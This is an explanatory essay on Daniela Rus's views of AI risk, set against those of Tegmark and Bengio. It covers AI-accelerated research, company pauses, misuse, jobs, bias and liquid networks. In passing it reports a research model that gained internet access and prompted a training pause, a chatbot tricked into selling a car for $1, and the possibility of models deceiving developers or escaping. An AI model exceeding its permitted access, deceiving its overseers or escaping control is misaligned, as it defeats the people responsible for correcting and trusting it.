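Warning signs have turned out to be hard to notice. One widely discussed sign is AI speeding up AI research, because this could set off the intelligence explosion that Good described. In May 2026, the independent AI evaluator METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report had concluded about this. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that the report's argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration.

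METR later got access to Anthropic's internal data, and in November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. So an outsider did detect a warning sign, which supports Rus's claim, but the public can't inspect much of the evidence.

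Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Acting on expectations gives a company earlier warning, which is what Rus wanted. But meeting the threshold does not force Anthropic to stop, and in February it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cite that decision in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, by The Next Web (November 2026).

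AI companies can slow their own development. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay.

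Such pauses gain little time. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled Anthropic's six-week delay. Its median estimate was that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The estimate does not count whatever Anthropic learns about safety during the delay, which could matter more than the extra days.

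Rus imagined a driver who sees trouble ahead and slows down. But when several companies are racing, one of them could slow down without much changing when the dangerous systems arrive. Slowing the whole field would take an agreement among the companies or a government to impose one, and she mentioned neither in her 2017 remarks. Her interviews with Automated and NOVA came out in May and July 2026, before METR's November assessment and both of these pauses, so they don't show whether the autumn's events have changed her mind.

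## The harms she puts first and the policies she favours

In her July 2025 talk in Geneva, Rus sorted the risks of AI by when she expects them to matter. According to Digital Watch's transcript, she said privacy breaches, misinformation and cyberattacks are already here and need immediate attention. She listed the effects on jobs and the erosion of expertise as medium-term risks, about which she is less certain. Her long-term risks were "big climate impacts" and loss of human agency, which may or may not refer to loss of control.

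This list is chronological, so it doesn't show whether she thinks phishing is worse than losing human agency. But most of her examples and remedies concern harms that have already begun.

### Supervillains

The supervillains Rus described in Geneva included scammers who used AI-generated video to impersonate a company's chief executive on a live call and persuaded an employee to transfer millions of dollars. She also mentioned Operation Overload, a propaganda campaign whose operators used free AI tools to make deepfake videos and fake news slides and to invent people.

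AI makes mass phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over money or passwords, much cheaper. Rus said in Geneva that one person can now generate thousands of personalized scam messages a minute, but a year later she told NOVA it was hundreds. Even at 500 messages a minute, a criminal who fools one recipient in 10,000 finds a new victim every 20 minutes.

Physical machines add further ways to do harm. Rus told NOVA that an attacker could use Wi-Fi to swap the controls in a car, so that a driver who tries to brake turns right instead. Researchers have already demonstrated attacks of this kind.

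Nearly all these cases are misuse, not loss of control. Her example of someone tricking a chatbot into selling an expensive car for $1 is harder to classify, because the customer misused the chatbot but the chatbot also failed to do what its owner wanted. Preventing this requires a model that keeps following its owner's instructions when someone tries to talk it out of them, which would also help against loss of control.

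None of these examples comes close to misuse on the scale of mass killing.

### Jobs

Rus tells people who fear for their jobs that AI automates tasks, not professions. She thinks AI can take over data work and predictable physical work, while people continue to apply expertise, manage others and do unpredictable physical work. In the book excerpt in Fast Company Middle East, she and Mone take interior design as an example. AI can measure a room, search catalogs for furniture and suggest layouts. The designer still has to judge what looks good and work out what the client wants, which the client rarely knows exactly.

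People may also keep doing a task because automating it costs too much. Rus's colleague Neil Thompson estimated that an AI vision system to inspect loaves would save a bakery with six bakers $14,000 a year, but might cost more than $1.7 million to install and nearly $250,000 a year to maintain. He expects automation to take decades unless costs fall quickly.

In that estimate, one small bakery pays for everything. If 1,000 bakeries could share a system, each would pay about $1,700 for installation and $250 a year for maintenance, and would recover the money within two months. Some costs, such as cameras, are hard to share, but developers of general-purpose models already spread most of their costs over millions of customers.

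A profession can also survive while many of its members lose their jobs. If AI takes over 40% of the work at a firm with five designers, three of them can do the rest. The other two will keep their jobs only if the firm finds more work. Rus and Mone acknowledge that higher productivity could lead to higher wages or to layoffs.

Her optimism about jobs is based mostly on history. The book cites a study led by the economist David Autor, which found that 60% of workers today have jobs that did not exist in 1940. She also expects slow population growth to cause a shortage of workers before there is a shortage of jobs. Her model for the future is the nurse practitioner, a role the United States created when it had too few doctors. Nurse practitioners handle routine care without a doctor's full training, and Rus imagines AI taking on similarly well-defined duties.

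This is reasonable for the AI she expects. But the historical argument holds only if people are better than machines at enough of the new jobs, and general AI could do those jobs too. Her view of work therefore depends on her forecast that such AI is far off.

She wants governments and employers to prepare. At a May 2022 panel, reported in New England Public Media's *Remarkable science*, she called for retraining programs that anticipate changes three to five years ahead.

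### Fairer and more private AI

Rus prefers technical remedies where they exist, and her group has worked on several. In her 2023 Boston Globe article, she warned that an algorithm trained on biased data will perform badly. She had already co-written a paper on this problem, *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Amini, Soleimany, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019).

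The paper is about face detection, the task of telling whether a picture contains a face. A detector trained mostly on light-skinned faces will miss more dark-skinned ones. Engineers could label every training picture by skin tone and balance the set by hand, but that is slow and covers only the features they think of. Amini and colleagues trained a network to learn how the faces varied, for instance in skin tone and pose, without these labels. They used it to estimate how common each combination of features was, then trained the detector on the rare ones more often.

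They tested the detector on photographs of African and European members of parliament. Its average error rate fell from about 5% to under 3%, and the variance in accuracy between four groups, divided by skin tone and gender, fell by about two-thirds. The method can't help with faces that are missing from the training data altogether. It also doesn't settle whether anyone should use the detector, since one that works on everybody would also be useful to a government that spies on its citizens.

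Rus told the 2022 panel about two techniques for protecting privacy. Differential privacy lets researchers learn from many people's data while revealing very little about any one person, usually by adding random noise. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. She said such techniques get "part of the way to privacy, but we need much more."

### What liquid networks can do

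Liquid networks are her main technical answer to AI's energy use and opacity. In *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2021), Hasani, Lechner, Amini and colleagues give the differential equation that a liquid neuron follows, where *x* is the neuron's activity:

d*x*/d*t* = −(1/τ + *f*) *x* + *f* *A*

τ is the neuron's basic time constant, *A* is a number fixed by training, and *f* is a learned function of the neuron's inputs and current activity. Because *f* appears in the first bracket, the inputs also change how quickly the neuron responds. Its effective time constant is τ/(1 + τ*f*), so if τ is one second, the effective time constant is one second when *f* is 0 and a fifth of a second when *f* is 4.

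Rus told NOVA that these networks "continue to learn after training." In the published design, however, the learned weights stay fixed and only the neurons' activity and speed of response change, so "adapt" is a better word than "learn."

Her comparison of 19 neurons with about 100,000 also leaves out the network that processes the camera image. In the original driving paper, *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani, Amini and colleagues did train a car to stay in its lane with 19 control neurons, but a conventional image-processing network first reduced the camera image to 32 features. Rus also told NOVA that the liquid model needs a couple of thousand parameters against half a million. With the image-processing network included, the total was about 75,000. That is still roughly a seventh of the size, which is an impressive reduction, but a much smaller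 one than she described.

The design has other advantages. In Geneva, Rus showed which parts of the scene each network relied on as it drove. The conventional one relied mostly on bushes and trees beside the road, while the liquid one relied on the horizon and the edges of the road, as people do. Chahine, Hasani, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, trained drones to fly to a target in a forest and then tested them in other seasons and surroundings. The liquid networks performed better under these changes than the conventional ones.

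Small models also help with some of the harms on her list. Rus says liquid networks use 100 to 1,000 times less energy than traditional models. Data can stay on a phone or in a car, where it is harder to intercept, and a car going 60 miles an hour doesn't have to wait for an answer from a distant data center.

Rus doesn't discuss how running AI on people's own devices makes misuse harder to detect and stop. A company that runs a model in its own data center can watch for fraud and cut off the user. Rus says that people download Liquid AI's open models about a million times a week, and that she runs them on her phone in airplane mode. Nobody can monitor someone who uses a model this way to do harm, although a small model will probably be less useful to them than a large one.

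Inspecting 19 neurons also does little to explain the largest models. Even Liquid AI's own language models, which have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, are far too big to follow neuron by neuron. Rus accepts that some problems will still need huge models in data centers. If small models replaced large ones for most everyday purposes, the world would use less energy and hand over less private data, but the systems that Hinton and Bengio worry about would still exist.

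### Stewardship

Rus calls her wider program "stewardship", meaning guiding AI so that it serves people and the planet. She told the Geneva audience that "it's not about slowing innovation." She also admitted that the aims of stewardship, including privacy, efficiency, transparency and fairness, conflict and that somebody has to balance them.

For Rus, stewardship starts before engineers build anything. When her group began its research on autonomous driving in 2015, it first held a meeting called "Autonomous Cars: What Can Go Wrong?" Engineers, philosophers, ethicists and science fiction writers brainstormed how a car could cause harm, to learn what guardrails it would need. Rus thinks technical guardrails can solve some problems, but others require laws and social agreements. She also wants everyone to understand roughly what AI can and cannot do, so that they are harder to fool.

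In the Boston Globe, Rus asked for a shared research cloud for universities, arguing that they can experiment more freely because they have "no rush to deploy." *The Mind's Mirror* calls for federal oversight of AI development and a requirement to tell consumers when AI has generated what they are looking at, according to a 2024 review in Publishers Weekly.

That reviewer approvingly called the book a "rosy assessment" and a "refreshing corrective to AI doomsaying." Kirkus Reviews found it "equitable" and thought it had something for both enthusiasts and skeptics. Michael Groen, a retired Marine Corps general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, praised the book in *Navigating the Perils and Promise of AI* but thought Rus and Mone worried too much, if anything. He found many of the harms they list "very speculative" or likely to be manageable. None of the three reviewers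 asks how stewardship would deal with an AI system that people could no longer correct.

Unlike Tegmark and Bengio, Rus doesn't say what should happen if a company wants to build a system that it can't show to be safe.

### Pauses, prohibitions and who signed

Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Tegmark, Bengio and Russell all signed it.

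No such pause followed. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reports that Tegmark considered the letter a success anyway because it had made the concern mainstream. He still wanted a pause and called the competition between companies "a race to the bottom."

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the institute's next proposal, a statement published in October 2025, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Bengio, who supports the ban because he wants scientists to work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming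 people," whether through misalignment or malicious use, and wants the public to have more say.

Rus has more in common with the 2023 signatories and the supporters of the 2025 statement than her remark about innovation suggests. The 2023 signatories wanted to stop only the race to ever-larger models, and asked for more transparent AI, audits and ways to identify synthetic content. Supporters of the 2025 statement want AI tools for medicine, energy and education, much as Rus does. The main disagreement is about the burden of proof. Tegmark and Bengio think developers of the most powerful systems should have to show that the systems are safe before building them. Rus treats safety as one of several goals to balance while development continues.

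Her approach lets society benefit from AI without waiting for a consensus that might never come. But balancing works best when people can correct their mistakes, and Tegmark and Bengio fear a mistake that nobody could correct. Rus has also said that AI is developing faster than effective governance. If so, either governance has to speed up or AI has to slow down, and stewardship offers only faster governance.

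The public lists of signatories reveal little about her views:

- **March 2023 pause letter.** Rus is not among the 110 or so prominent signatories that the institute listed that May, out of more than 27,000.
- **May 2023 extinction statement.** The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Her name is not among the several hundred displayed on its page. Those of Tegmark and three other MIT professors, Phillip Isola, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Pattie Maes, are.
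- **October 2025 superintelligence statement.** Hardin names more than twenty supporters, and Rus is not one of them. The full list is far longer, with 71,390 signatures on the page of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

People leave such letters unsigned for many reasons, including never having received one. Signing isn't strong evidence of a person's views either. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter and heard back from 37. Almost none of those 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect an apocalypse. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

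### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and colleagues argue in the Noema essay *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Lawmakers have limited time and funders have limited money, so what they spend on a hypothetical superintelligence can't go toward addressing fraud or bias.

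Rus does not seem to have made this argument herself. In Geneva she said that short-term risks need immediate attention, which is compatible with worrying about later ones. Justin Werfel, a Harvard roboticist who appeared with her on the 2022 panel, came closer to making it. He said that killer robots weren't something to worry about, and that people trusting self-driving cars too much was a better place to start. Rus's own remark that day, that AI is "not at the point of taking down the world," was about timing.

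The best evidence on public attention is against the argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, and immediate harms worried them more throughout. The experiments don't show how legislators or funders divide their time and money, for which the two sets of concerns probably compete more.

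Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organized the extinction statement, said in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments and the industry must confront the threat to human existence as they grapple with misuse and misinformation. The pause letter's signatories also had mixed motives. Many of those who answered Struckman and Kupiec were worried about misinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power.

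Several of Rus's policies would help with both kinds of risk. Academics with enough computing power to look inside language models could study why one model turns down a loan applicant and whether another is deceiving its developers. Better security makes it harder for criminals to steal a model and for a model to escape. But a researcher who spends three years making face detection fairer can't use that time to learn how to correct a system more capable than its developers, and stewardship doesn't include a rule for how many people should work on each problem.
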